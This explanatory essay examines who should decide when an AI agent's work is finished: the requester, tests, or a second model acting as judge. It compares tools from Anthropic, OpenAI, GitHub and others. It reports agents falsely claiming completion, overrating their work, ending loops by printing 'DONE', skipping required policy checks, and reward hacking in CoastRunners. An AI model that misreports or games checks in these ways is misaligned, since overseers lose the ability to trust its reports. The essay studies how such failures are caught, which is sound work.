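# Can a model decide that an AI agent's work is finished, in place of the person who asked for it?

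## What it means for an agent to be finished

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and picks its next step. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and speed up software, and companies use them to handle refunds and change bookings. Many of these jobs take several rounds of work, and after each round the job has to be judged either finished or in need of another round. The person who asked for the work can decide this, or the decision can be left to a set of tests or to a second language model that reads what the agent did. Whether the second model can stand in for the person depends partly on how well it judges and partly on what "finished" means, since people use the word for at least three different things.

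### Where the decision to stop falls

Software called a harness runs the model's tools, keeps the record and starts or ends the model's turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

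An agent stops when it doesn't call another tool. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the command-line version of its Copilot agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. But a model that has run out of things to try stops in the same way as one that has finished the job. Bolin notes that the closing message may only be a follow-up question. GitHub therefore uses one signal for the end of the loop, whatever the reason, and another that fires only if the model declares the task complete. If the loop ends without that declaration while Copilot is running unattended, the harness reminds the model that the task is still open, warns it not to declare completion while errors or steps remain, and restarts the loop. The declaration still comes from the model that did the work.

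In an ordinary conversation the user checks it. Bolin's sample dialogue has the agent report that it added an architecture diagram, and the user answers that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Work resumes. The user is acting here as a completion gate, meaning whatever decides that the loop may stop. One pass of the agent's work, up to the point where the gate rules on it, is an iteration, and it can contain a single tool call or hundreds. (Vendors mostly speak of "turns", but GitHub counts every call to the model as a turn, while Bolin counts everything between the user's message and the agent's reply.)

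### Approving a command and accepting the work

The completion gate is separate from the permission prompts that many agents show. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews those actions instead. Neither mode lets that second model decide when the work should stop. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a separate command that has a small model check a written condition after each iteration. Setting a goal doesn't change the permission mode.

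Who approves an agent's commands and who decides that its work is finished are therefore independent choices. Users can approve every command but let a model decide when the work is finished, or they can let a model approve the commands and then read the result themselves before accepting it.

The two decisions also require different information. An approver decides whether to allow one action before it happens, while a completion gate checks whether all the actions taken together completed the task. Approving every command doesn't replace the second check, because the approver never sees a command that the agent forgot to run.

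### Three standards of completion

Suppose the operator of an online shop (the person who sets the task, and whose intent the work should serve) tells an agent to bring 95th-percentile checkout latency below 120 ms with the correctness tests passing. This means that 95 out of 100 checkouts must go through in less than 120 ms. That instruction is also the completion condition, the written statement of what must be true for the work to count as finished. Latency is 180 ms when the agent starts. The instruction's wording follows a sample goal in OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, and the rest of the example is invented.

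In the first version of the story, the agent finds a slow database query, adds an index, and runs the correctness tests, which pass. It then reports that latency is below 120 ms, but it never ran the benchmark, and the true latency is 135 ms. This is plausible completion, which means that the work looks finished to someone who sees only the available record. How plausible it looks depends on how much of the record that person reads. The closing message gives no cause for doubt, but the full transcript, which includes every message, tool call and tool result, contains no benchmark run.

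Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between the transcript and the outcome. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but has not, and honest failure when it admits that it could not. Among 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Advani counted 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and could not classify the other 361. The labels come from matching phrases in the agent's last message, which is a crude method, though human labels agreed with them in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently, false success made up 3% of failures, compared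 with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. Advani does not claim that the checking causes the difference, since only one of the three domains works this way.

Now suppose the agent does run the benchmark. To reduce latency, it stores prices in a cache so that checkout no longer has to look them up. Latency falls to 95 ms. The tests pass, because none of them changes a price and then buys something. Both halves of the condition are met, and the agent's report is accurate. But the cache refreshes only once a day, at midnight, so when the shop raises a price at nine in the morning, customers keep paying the old price for the rest of the day. Nobody at the shop wanted that, and rerunning the benchmark and the tests would not reveal it.

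In the last version, the agent merges several database queries into one. Latency falls to 110 ms, the tests pass, prices stay current, and the shop has what it wanted. Judged only by the written condition, this job looks the same as the one with stale prices, because both end with passing tests and latency below 120 ms.

Work that fails its stated condition can still satisfy the person who asked for it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from tau2-bench. The model failed the evaluation as written but, by Anthropic's account, found the user a better solution. Similarly, the shop's agent might stop at 121 ms because cutting the last millisecond would mean dropping a fraud check, and the operator might well be pleased. Work can also meet its condition without looking finished, for instance if the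 agent ran the benchmark but the output never reached the transcript.

It is harder to say how often work passes its check but still gives the operator grounds to object. Advani describes a study by Cao and colleagues (2026) of "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state by breaking the rules, for example by skipping a policy check that the company requires. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, violated procedure. Even the low end is a substantial share, but the range is very wide, and the study relied partly on model judges, whose reliability is itself in doubt.

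### False passes and false fails

A completion gate can accept unfinished work, which is a false pass, or reject finished work, which is a false fail. Whether a verdict counts as either error depends on the standard used to judge the work. A model that passes the shop's stale prices is right about the written condition but wrong about what the operator wanted, so a count of false passes means little unless we know which of these standards was used. A false pass also differs from a false success, which is the agent's false claim that the work is complete. A false success leads to a false pass only if the gate accepts the claim.

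In a loop, the two errors have different consequences. A false pass ends the work. The 135 ms checkout goes live, and nobody looks at it again because everyone thinks the job is done. Advani makes this point about customer service, where the refund never arrives and the company finds out only after the damage has accumulated. A false fail leads to another iteration, which takes time and money and risks that an agent told to keep improving finished work will break it.

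The risk of a false pass grows each time unfinished work is checked. Suppose a judge (a model acting as the gate) wrongly passes unfinished work 5% of the time and checks a job ten times before it is finished. If its errors are independent, the chance that the loop stops too early is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. False fails do not build up in this way. A judge that wrongly rejects finished work 20% of the time adds an average of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of an iteration.

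A real judge's errors are probably not independent. If they all fall on the same few jobs, the chance of an early stop stays near 5%. But false fails then do more harm, because a judge that rejects finished work for some fixed reason will reject it again, and the loop will run until it hits a limit or a person steps in.

Studies of judges often report two statistics, AUROC and Cohen's kappa. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Given one false success and one real success, a judge with an AUROC of 0.65 would rate the false one as more suspicious 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, and 1.0 is full agreement. Two reviewers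 who each pass 90% of jobs at random will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero.

### What the operator wanted

Researchers have written about the idea that an agent should serve what a person wants, not just what the person wrote down. In the best-known definition, from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano calls this intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

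Christiano uses "trying" to make the definition about the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges, A is aligned even though H gets the wrong fruit. Likewise, an agent that cached the shop's prices may have been trying to do exactly what the operator wanted, without knowing how often prices change. Even a perfectly aligned agent, in this sense, would still need a completion gate, because the gate is there to check the result. Christiano adds that an aligned AI would weigh whether to ask H about apples and oranges, given how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. He also concedes that "what H wants" is an even more problematic notion than "trying".

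*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several things that notion could mean. An agent aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got what he asked for in this sense, and so did the developers who trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled forever, collecting points, and never finished the race. An agent aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means. Gabriel thinks this may require understanding the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. The shop's condition does not mention current prices, presumably because anyone who has run a shop takes them for granted.

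An agent could also go by revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows. A judge might search the shop's past decisions for signs of what it cares about. But many different goals fit the same behaviour, a difficulty Gabriel takes from earlier work by Ng and Russell. A shop that has never cached a price may care a great deal about accuracy, or may never have considered caching. Behaviour also reveals little about situations that people rarely meet. Later writers mostly share these doubts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as useful evidence of a person's values but not as the target of alignment.

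Gabriel's list also includes informed preferences, interests and moral values, partly because people can intend foolish or harmful things. Those concerns matter mainly for deciding whether an agent should take a job at all. The gap between instruction and intention matters most for deciding whether a job is finished, and people who build and use agents disagree about who or what should be trusted to close it.

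One position is that a fresh model that didn't do the work should read the record and decide whether the condition for finishing has been met, as in Anthropic's goal command. Another is that the decision should be based on tests, benchmarks and other concrete evidence, which is the principle behind OpenAI's version of the command. The third is that the operator should decide, because they may not know, for example, that a diagram needs a bike shed until they see it.

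## The case for letting a second model decide

The first reason to use a second model is that agents judge their own work badly. They often stop too early and tend to overrate what they have done. VentureBeat gives the example of an agent that migrates a codebase and leaves a pipeline that looks green, although several pieces never compiled and nobody notices for days.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of building whole applications with long-running agents. It attributes some early stopping to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some models start wrapping up as they approach what they take to be the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to do this, while Opus 4.5 mostly did not. Agents' tendency to overrate their own work has been harder to get rid of. They tend to praise it even when a person can easily see that it is mediocre, especially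 in fields like design, where no test can settle whether the work is good.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent an open-ended task and measured each change it made on simulated users it could not access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed flat or got worse. Because the agent's verdict was always "better", it gave no information about which changes had helped. When that verdict decided which changes to keep, the loop kept all of them, and the product ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. This was a preliminary pilot with a single agent.

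Supporters of a second model doubt that having the operator check the work adds much in practice. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the manual for a command in its agent Hermes, recommends the command for jobs where the operator would otherwise have to say "keep going" three times. Someone who types this without reading the work has not judged it, and the agent may have sat idle all night waiting for them.

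Supporters also think that a fresh model is easier to make strict. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies Prithvi Rajasekaran as the engineering lead behind Anthropic's work. Rajasekaran says a separate evaluator is still a language model inclined to be generous to what language models produce, but has found that making it sceptical is "far more tractable than making a generator critical of its own work". That seems plausible, since the evaluator has only one question to answer and didn't produce the work it is judging. Sean Brownell, a solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat that "the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it's done."

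### When the worker declares itself done

Some popular designs don't use a second model. In Copilot's unattended mode, the agent itself declares the task complete, and GitHub states that Copilot makes no hidden model calls for evaluation or completion checking. When the declaration is missing, the harness therefore sends the same reminder whatever state the work is in, like a person who types "keep going" without looking at the work.

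The Ralph loop, named after Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*, is cruder still. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, describes it as a one-line script that feeds the same prompt to a coding agent over and over. On each pass, the agent starts with an empty context window, reads a plan from a file, picks the most important item and works only on that. It has to save whatever it learns to files for the next pass. Willison (2025), in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, recounts that Huntley used the method to build a programming language called Cursed, starting from a request for something like Golang with Gen Z slang for keywords.

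Huntley's script never ends, so it has no check for whether the work is finished. Huntley judges that himself. He lets tests and other automatic checks reject bad code, which he calls "backpressure", but he also watches the output for bad habits, throws out the to-do list when it goes wrong, and decides what to do on mornings when the code no longer compiles. He reports that Claude tends to write minimal and placeholder implementations, so he forbids them in a prompt in capital letters and runs more loops to find any that slip through. But more loops can't fix a bad instruction, and Huntley's specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways for a month before he noticed.

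With Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, the user supplies a prompt, a limit on iterations and a phrase such as "DONE". Whenever the agent tries to end the session, the plugin feeds it the same prompt again, until the agent prints the phrase or reaches the limit. The plugin only matches text, so the agent can end the loop by printing "DONE" even if the work is unfinished.

With both Copilot and the plugin, the agent that does the work also decides whether it is finished. It has seen everything it did, but it can interpret the operator's condition only through the assumptions that produced the work. If the shop's agent that added an index and never ran the benchmark believes the index was enough, it declares the task complete or prints "DONE", and checkout goes live at 135 ms. The loop helps only if the agent holds back its declaration, because it might then think to run the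 benchmark on a later pass. The agent that cached the prices would also stop, but with better reason, because its benchmark and tests did meet the condition.

### When a second model reads the transcript

Claude Code's goal command hands the verdict to a different model. The operator types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and Anthropic has the agent start work at once, with the condition itself as its instruction. At the end of each turn the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

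- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records it as failed.

Unlike Copilot's reminder, the small model's output includes a reason the work isn't finished. Within seconds, the agent can get the same feedback that a person reading the transcript might give, such as that it hasn't shown a benchmark result yet. Anthropic describes the cost of the check as typically negligible next to that of the agent's own turns. The harness skips the check while background work is running, and it returns control to the user if the agent goes several turns without using a tool.

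The small model cannot call tools and has access only to what the agent has brought into the conversation, so Anthropic advises operators to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. A good condition specifies a measurable end state, the check that should prove it, and anything that must not change along the way. "All tests in test/auth pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the transcript.

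Operators can also limit a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the small model judges from the conversation, as it does the rest of the condition. The whole condition then becomes true after the twentieth turn whether or not the tests pass. An operator who finds the goal marked as achieved may still have to check whether the tests passed or the run reached its turn limit.

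OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* documents a similar command, run_goal, in an open toolkit for coding agents. The agent works until it considers itself finished. A judge then checks the transcript for file contents, command output and test results. It returns a score for how likely it is that the whole objective is provably done, a yes or no, and a description of what is missing. If the answer is no, the harness sends that description to the agent and runs it again, for up to ten rounds by default. If the rounds run out, the harness marks the job "capped" rather than "complete", so the operator can tell the two outcomes apart.

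If the judge's reply is unreadable, OpenHands treats it as "not complete". Nous Research does the same when its judge breaks down. Both choices risk a false fail to avoid a false pass, and the cap limits the number of false fails.

OpenHands does not show the judge the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives before any task. The developers say that it contains no evidence about the goal and that leaving it out saves money. That is reasonable if the system prompt only explains how to use the tools. But if the shop had put its house rules there, including one that customers must always pay the current price, the agent would have broken a rule that the judge never saw.

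Hermes gives its judge far less to read. By default, Nous Research sends it the goal and roughly the last 4 KB of the agent's final response. In the checkout example, the agent never ran a benchmark, and a judge that reads the whole transcript has a fair chance of detecting that, particularly if the condition requires the benchmark's output. Hermes's judge would see only the agent's confident claim that latency is below 120 ms. Nous Research instructs the judge to pass a goal only when the response explicitly confirms completion or clearly produces the final deliverable, and the agent's false report does explicitly confirm completion.

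To guard against this, operators can attach what Nous Research calls a completion contract, which makes the judge require concrete evidence, such as a command result. They can write the contract themselves or have a model expand it from one line. The software gives the drafting model the same role as the judge, and work starts immediately after drafting. Unless the operator stops to read the draft, models both write and apply the test for whether the work is finished.

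None of these judges is likely to prevent the stale prices. The transcript shows a benchmark result of 95 ms and all tests passing, and the operator asked about nothing else. A careful reader might notice that the cache refreshes only at midnight, but the condition doesn't depend on that. The operator could have required that prices stay current, if they had thought of it.

A better judge wouldn't help where the transcript lacks the evidence. Park and Choi tested a strong judge that read the product's full text, each change and its own past verdicts. Of the cycles it accepted, 44% had made things worse for the simulated users, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where anyone could verify success from the product itself, its false acceptances fell to zero. Park and Choi conclude that the gap comes from what the judge can see, not from the judge's quality. A pilot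 with two tasks can't establish that in general, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's advice about which conditions to write.

### When the evaluator uses the product

If the judge is limited by seeing only the transcript, the obvious remedy is to let it inspect the work directly. An experimental Claude Code feature lets users replace the single model call with a second agent, which can read files and run commands for up to 50 rounds of tool use before deciding whether the first agent may stop. Anthropic still recommends ordinary scripts for production work. Rajasekaran's harness takes direct inspection much further.

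The system has three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds the product one feature at a time. Before coding each feature, it proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on what "done" will mean. Once the feature is built, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would, checking the interface, the server and the database. It scores the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

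Rajasekaran compared this three-agent system with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a retro video game maker. The single agent's application looked about right at first, but the game didn't respond to any input. The code linking the characters to the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though the physics were rough and one wall was too high to jump.

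The comparison covers only one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The single agent also worked without the planner, which had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features across ten stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. The evaluator's own findings are better evidence. In a later run with Opus 4.6, the harness took about four hours and $124 to build a music production program. The evaluator reported in one round that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Both faults would be easy to miss in a screenshot or in a report by the agent that built the program.

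By then Rajasekaran had switched the evaluator from checking after every feature to checking only at the end of the run. Opus 4.6 handled many tasks on its own that Opus 4.5 had not, and on those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead. It still helped with parts of the work at the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. A team that switches to a stronger model would therefore have to find out which parts are at the new model's limit before deciding whether a second model is worth paying for.

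The evaluator wasn't strict at first. In early runs it would find a real problem and then "talk itself into deciding" that the problem didn't matter, and it rarely tested unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from a person's, and rewrote its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, so a person's judgement, added beforehand, accounted for much of the evaluator's strictness. Even then, bugs survived in features that the evaluator hadn't explored thoroughly.

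A related experiment on web page design ran between 5 and 15 iterations per page. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. Both the generator and the evaluator had the grading criteria in their instructions, and the wording of the criteria also affected the designs. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. Claude can't hear, so even though the evaluator could use the music program, its feedback on musical taste was of little use.

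At the shop, this kind of evaluator would run the benchmark itself, find 135 ms and send the work back. It might still miss the stale prices, because a test purchase would look normal unless someone changed a price first. The evaluator would do that only if the agreed criteria included it or if it came up with the test unprompted. A planner that had to write out everything a shop needs might well include current prices, but that would be a model's guess about what this operator wants, in a document the operator may never read. The harness lets its evaluator inspect the work most closely, but it also gives the operator the least say in writing the condition.

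### Whether the second model shares the worker's blind spots

A common objection, which applies to most of the tools in use, is that a second copy of the same model isn't really a second opinion. OpenHands' sample code uses the same model for both roles, and Hermes defaults to the user's main model. Strands Agents' *GoalLoop*, another add-on that retries until a judge accepts the result, builds its judge from the worker's model by default. Claude Code uses a smaller model from the same developer.

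The objection combines two separate concerns. A judge might favour work because it recognises the work as its own, which researchers call self-preference. Or it might be impartial but miss the same things as the model that did the work, because both have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Self-preference looked like the more serious problem a few years ago. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that judges give higher scores to text they identify as their own. But a judge that picks its own wrong answer over someone else's right one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, in which case it could have picked a wrong answer from anyone.

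Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. Let s(x, A, B) be the probability that a judge votes for answer A over answer B to question x. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, found another model whose answer was also worse than the reference, and computed

Δ(x) = s(x, judge's own answer, reference) − s(x, other model's answer, reference).

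Both answers should lose, so a judge that favours itself should produce a positive difference. When this test was applied to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

Some bias toward the models' own answers remained. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own wrong answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. The models tested were mostly older and smaller, and they were choosing between two answers, whereas a completion judge assesses a single piece of work.

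Newer results point the same way. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) comes closest to testing a completion judge. It has models mark an agent's tool calls and compares their marks with a program's. GPT-5.4 overrated its own tool calls by 0.012 on average, well within the range of its errors on four other models (−0.024 to +0.034). But when it marked the order of the steps, it overrated itself by 0.172 and any other model by at most 0.008. Whether a job is finished can depend on that order, because a benchmark that the shop's agent ran before its last edit did not test the code that goes live.

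*CAREBench* (2026) also found no strong pattern of frontier models favouring their own families, although it had them grade replies on child safety.

A judge's scores may depend more on who it is told did the work than on who actually did it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models assess sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so that writing style couldn't reveal who had picked them. It reports that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose choices they were scoring. Scores rose when a label attributed the choices to the judge and fell when it attributed them to someone else, whether or not the label was true. Developers could therefore make a judge harsher by telling it that another agent did the work. That wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate, since a judge that marks everything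 down will also reject more finished work.

Shared errors are harder to get rid of. Suppose an agent leaves a serious defect in 20% of its jobs, and its judge misses 10% of all defects. If the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, the judge approves defective work in 2% of all jobs. If the two miss the same kinds of defects, those left in the work are the ones the judge is worst at finding. If it misses half of them, the figure rises to 10%, and testing the judge on defects planted by programmers would not have revealed the problem.

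Choosing a judge from another company ought to help, but the evidence conflicts on how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, did so substantially more often. So did more accurate models, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two responses was better, and found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same one. The second result should probably count for more here because it is newer and concerns judging, though neither study tested judgments of whether an agent had finished a task.

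Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, from different vendors, at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of the decision models made, even at high effort. One of several possible causes, which the study could not separate, is that every judge read the criteria literally and didn't know the unstated conventions that human raters followed. If that is right, some of what looks like a shared blind spot comes from the wording of the condition, and changing the judge won't remove it. The shop's stale prices are an example.

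According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, panels of different judges reduce self-preference, but the independence they gain is partial and depends on how diverse the members are. Training a judge for the purpose may do more. OpenHands (2026) trained a separate critic, partly on whether code survived after an agent wrote it, and had it choose among eight attempts at each of a set of programming problems on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The critic picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. When it could stop as soon as an attempt looked good enough, it needed 1.35 attempts on average and still beat random choice by 17.7 points. These are the developer's own figures, and they show that a second model can help tell whether work succeeded, but not that it can do so well enough to accept the work without anyone else looking.

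Some supporters of a second model would limit what it decides. Brownell told VentureBeat that the loop works best for jobs with a verifiable end state, such as migrations or broken test suites, and that a person's decision matters far more when a task calls for design judgement. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about who should declare the work done.

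## The case for letting tests and other evidence decide

In the first version of the shop's story, the agent reported that checkout latency was below 120 ms without having run the benchmark. Nobody has to judge whether that report is true, because a script can run the benchmark, find 135 ms and send the agent back to work. The correctness tests are just as easy to check. A test program returns an exit code, which is zero if everything passed, and the harness can read that code without reading anything the agent wrote. A program can also check whether a refund went through by looking in the database.

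Supporters of this position think that wherever such a check exists, it should close the task, rather than a model's opinion or a tired reviewer's. A deterministic check gives the same answer for the same input, so an agent's confident closing message has no effect on it. It is also more reliable over a long loop, because a model judge has another chance to pass unfinished work by mistake each time it checks, while a test that fails on that work will fail every time.

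Benchmark results are less clear-cut because latency varies from run to run. If the true figure is 121 ms, an agent that keeps rerunning the benchmark will eventually get a reading below 120. For this reason, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends requiring several passes in a row. It also cites earlier research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback did not reliably improve and could get worse. A test result is outside feedback, and it may give the agent information that rereading its own work would not.

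### What Codex requires before a goal is complete

OpenAI designed its goal command around this idea. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the command, released in April 2026, as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. After each turn, if the goal is still active and within budget and nothing else is waiting, the harness sends the agent a prompt that restates the objective. Before the agent can declare the work complete, the prompt requires it to audit the objective against concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. OpenAI says a model's belief that the work is probably done is not enough.

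The text of the goal does two jobs. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, it is both the agent's starting prompt and the standard for deciding whether the task is complete. Anything the operator leaves out is therefore missing from the work and from the check. To reduce that risk, OpenAI lists six things that a good goal defines, and its fuller version of the checkout goal includes all of them:

- The outcome is a 95th-percentile checkout latency below 120 ms.
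- The verification surface, meaning the evidence that will prove the outcome, is the checkout benchmark.
- The constraint is that the correctness tests keep passing.
- The boundaries limit the agent to the checkout service, the benchmark's files and the related tests.
- The iteration policy tells the agent to record what it changed, what the benchmark showed and which experiment to try next.
- The blocked stop condition covers the case where the benchmark won't run or no valid path remains. The agent then stops and reports what it tried, what it found and what it needs.

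By this standard, the goal is unfinished if latency falls from 180 ms to only 135 ms, or if it falls below 120 ms but the correctness tests fail.

Running out of budget doesn't count as success either. When the agent reaches its token limit, OpenAI has it stop substantive work, summarise its progress and name the next useful step. In Codex, "budget_limited" is a separate state from "achieved", so an operator can tell the two apart (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*). In Claude Code, the two are harder to distinguish when an operator writes a turn limit into the condition. The separation is useful because, as Vaughan notes, Codex's prompt also gives the model a running count of its remaining tokens to help it judge when to wrap up.

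OpenAI advises against using a goal when it's unclear what counts as finished. An agent can't check its work against "Make this better", or against "Refactor this code" unless the operator adds an expected end state, tests and constraints. A goal can also be too narrow. Given "Fix the failing checkout test", the agent may work on the wrong code if the fault is in other software that checkout depends on.

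Evidence can support a more detailed result than pass or fail. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex tried to reproduce the results of *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about neural trading strategies. The paper doesn't supply the random seeds or the trained networks, so Codex couldn't replay the work exactly. Its goal was to produce a report that separated what it had reproduced from what it had only approximated and what it could not attempt. Such a report is probably more useful for research than a verdict of "complete".

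### A model still reads the evidence

In Codex, the model that did the work looks at the evidence and marks the goal complete, though OpenAI describes the design by saying that "the evidence decides whether it is done." The user or the system controls whether a goal pauses, resumes or runs out of budget. Letting the working model decide makes Codex closer to Copilot than to Claude Code, but OpenAI requires an audit before the model marks a goal complete.

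An agent that audits its own work has to choose the evidence and interpret it. The shop's agent might run the benchmark on a copy of the code without its last edit, or run it three times and report the lowest figure. Either would put a real benchmark result in the transcript, and an agent could do either by mistake.

Forward Future's *codex completion contract loop*, a published recipe for Codex users, is meant to make this harder. The agent marks each requirement as proved, weak, missing or contradicted, and may complete the goal only when all are proved. It finishes with a table that matches requirements to evidence. An operator can check this table much faster than a transcript, but the agent fills it in, so a benchmark run on the wrong code could still appear there as proof.

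In a stricter arrangement, the agent has no part in the verdict. The harness runs a fixed script and ends the loop only if the exit code is zero, and the agent has no permission to edit the script or the tests. Anthropic recommends ordinary scripts of this kind for production work. No model interprets anything at the moment of decision, so the slogan is close to literally true, though someone still had to use judgement when writing the script.

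### What published loops rely on

Macedo ranks the possible checks on a five-level ladder. Macedo read all 50 entries in the Loop Library, Forward Future's public catalogue of loop designs, and recorded which level each one mainly relied on.

| Level | What decides | Examples | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic check | Exit code, expected output | 50% |
| 2 | Rule | Style checker, required format | 20% |
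| 3 | Delayed field result | Deployment, customer response | 6% |
| 4 | Model judge | Score against a rubric | 22% |
| 5 | Human checkpoint | A person's approval | 2% |

70% of the loops rely mainly on levels 1 and 2, which Macedo calls the autonomous zone because those checks can run immediately without anyone present. Eleven loops rely mainly on a model judge, and most of them separate the judge from the agent that does the work. For those cases, Macedo advises against treating level 4 as if it were level 1.

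Human approval appears somewhere in 36% of the loops, but only one relies mainly on a human checkpoint. Most of that approval is for actions that are destructive, financial or visible to outsiders, so a loop that requires it may still use a test to decide whether the work is finished.

These figures describe how people design loops, not how well the loops work, because Macedo didn't run any of them. Macedo also classified the entries alone, and another reader might have classified some differently because the ladder's levels overlap. It puts exit codes at level 1 and tests at level 3, but most test programs return an exit code. The catalogue isn't a random sample either, and a collection of reusable loops may attract tasks with easy checks, because a loop that depends on its author's taste is hard to share.

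The order of the levels is also open to question. It ranks checks by how objective and immediate they are, which may differ from how well they capture what the operator wanted. At the shop, the level 1 tests all passed while customers were paying yesterday's prices. A complaint from one of those customers would have revealed the problem, but complaints are only level 3.

### What tests did for the port of Bun

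The best example of what tests can do comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so his account isn't neutral, but it is detailed and includes much of what went wrong.

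Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the final change added just over a million lines. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

No one could have compared that much code line by line in 11 days. But Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old version and the new one. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, calls this a crucial factor, because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a set of checks that any version of the program has to pass. On one Linux system the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks of Bun's behavior. Two days after the first full run on Bun's build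 servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

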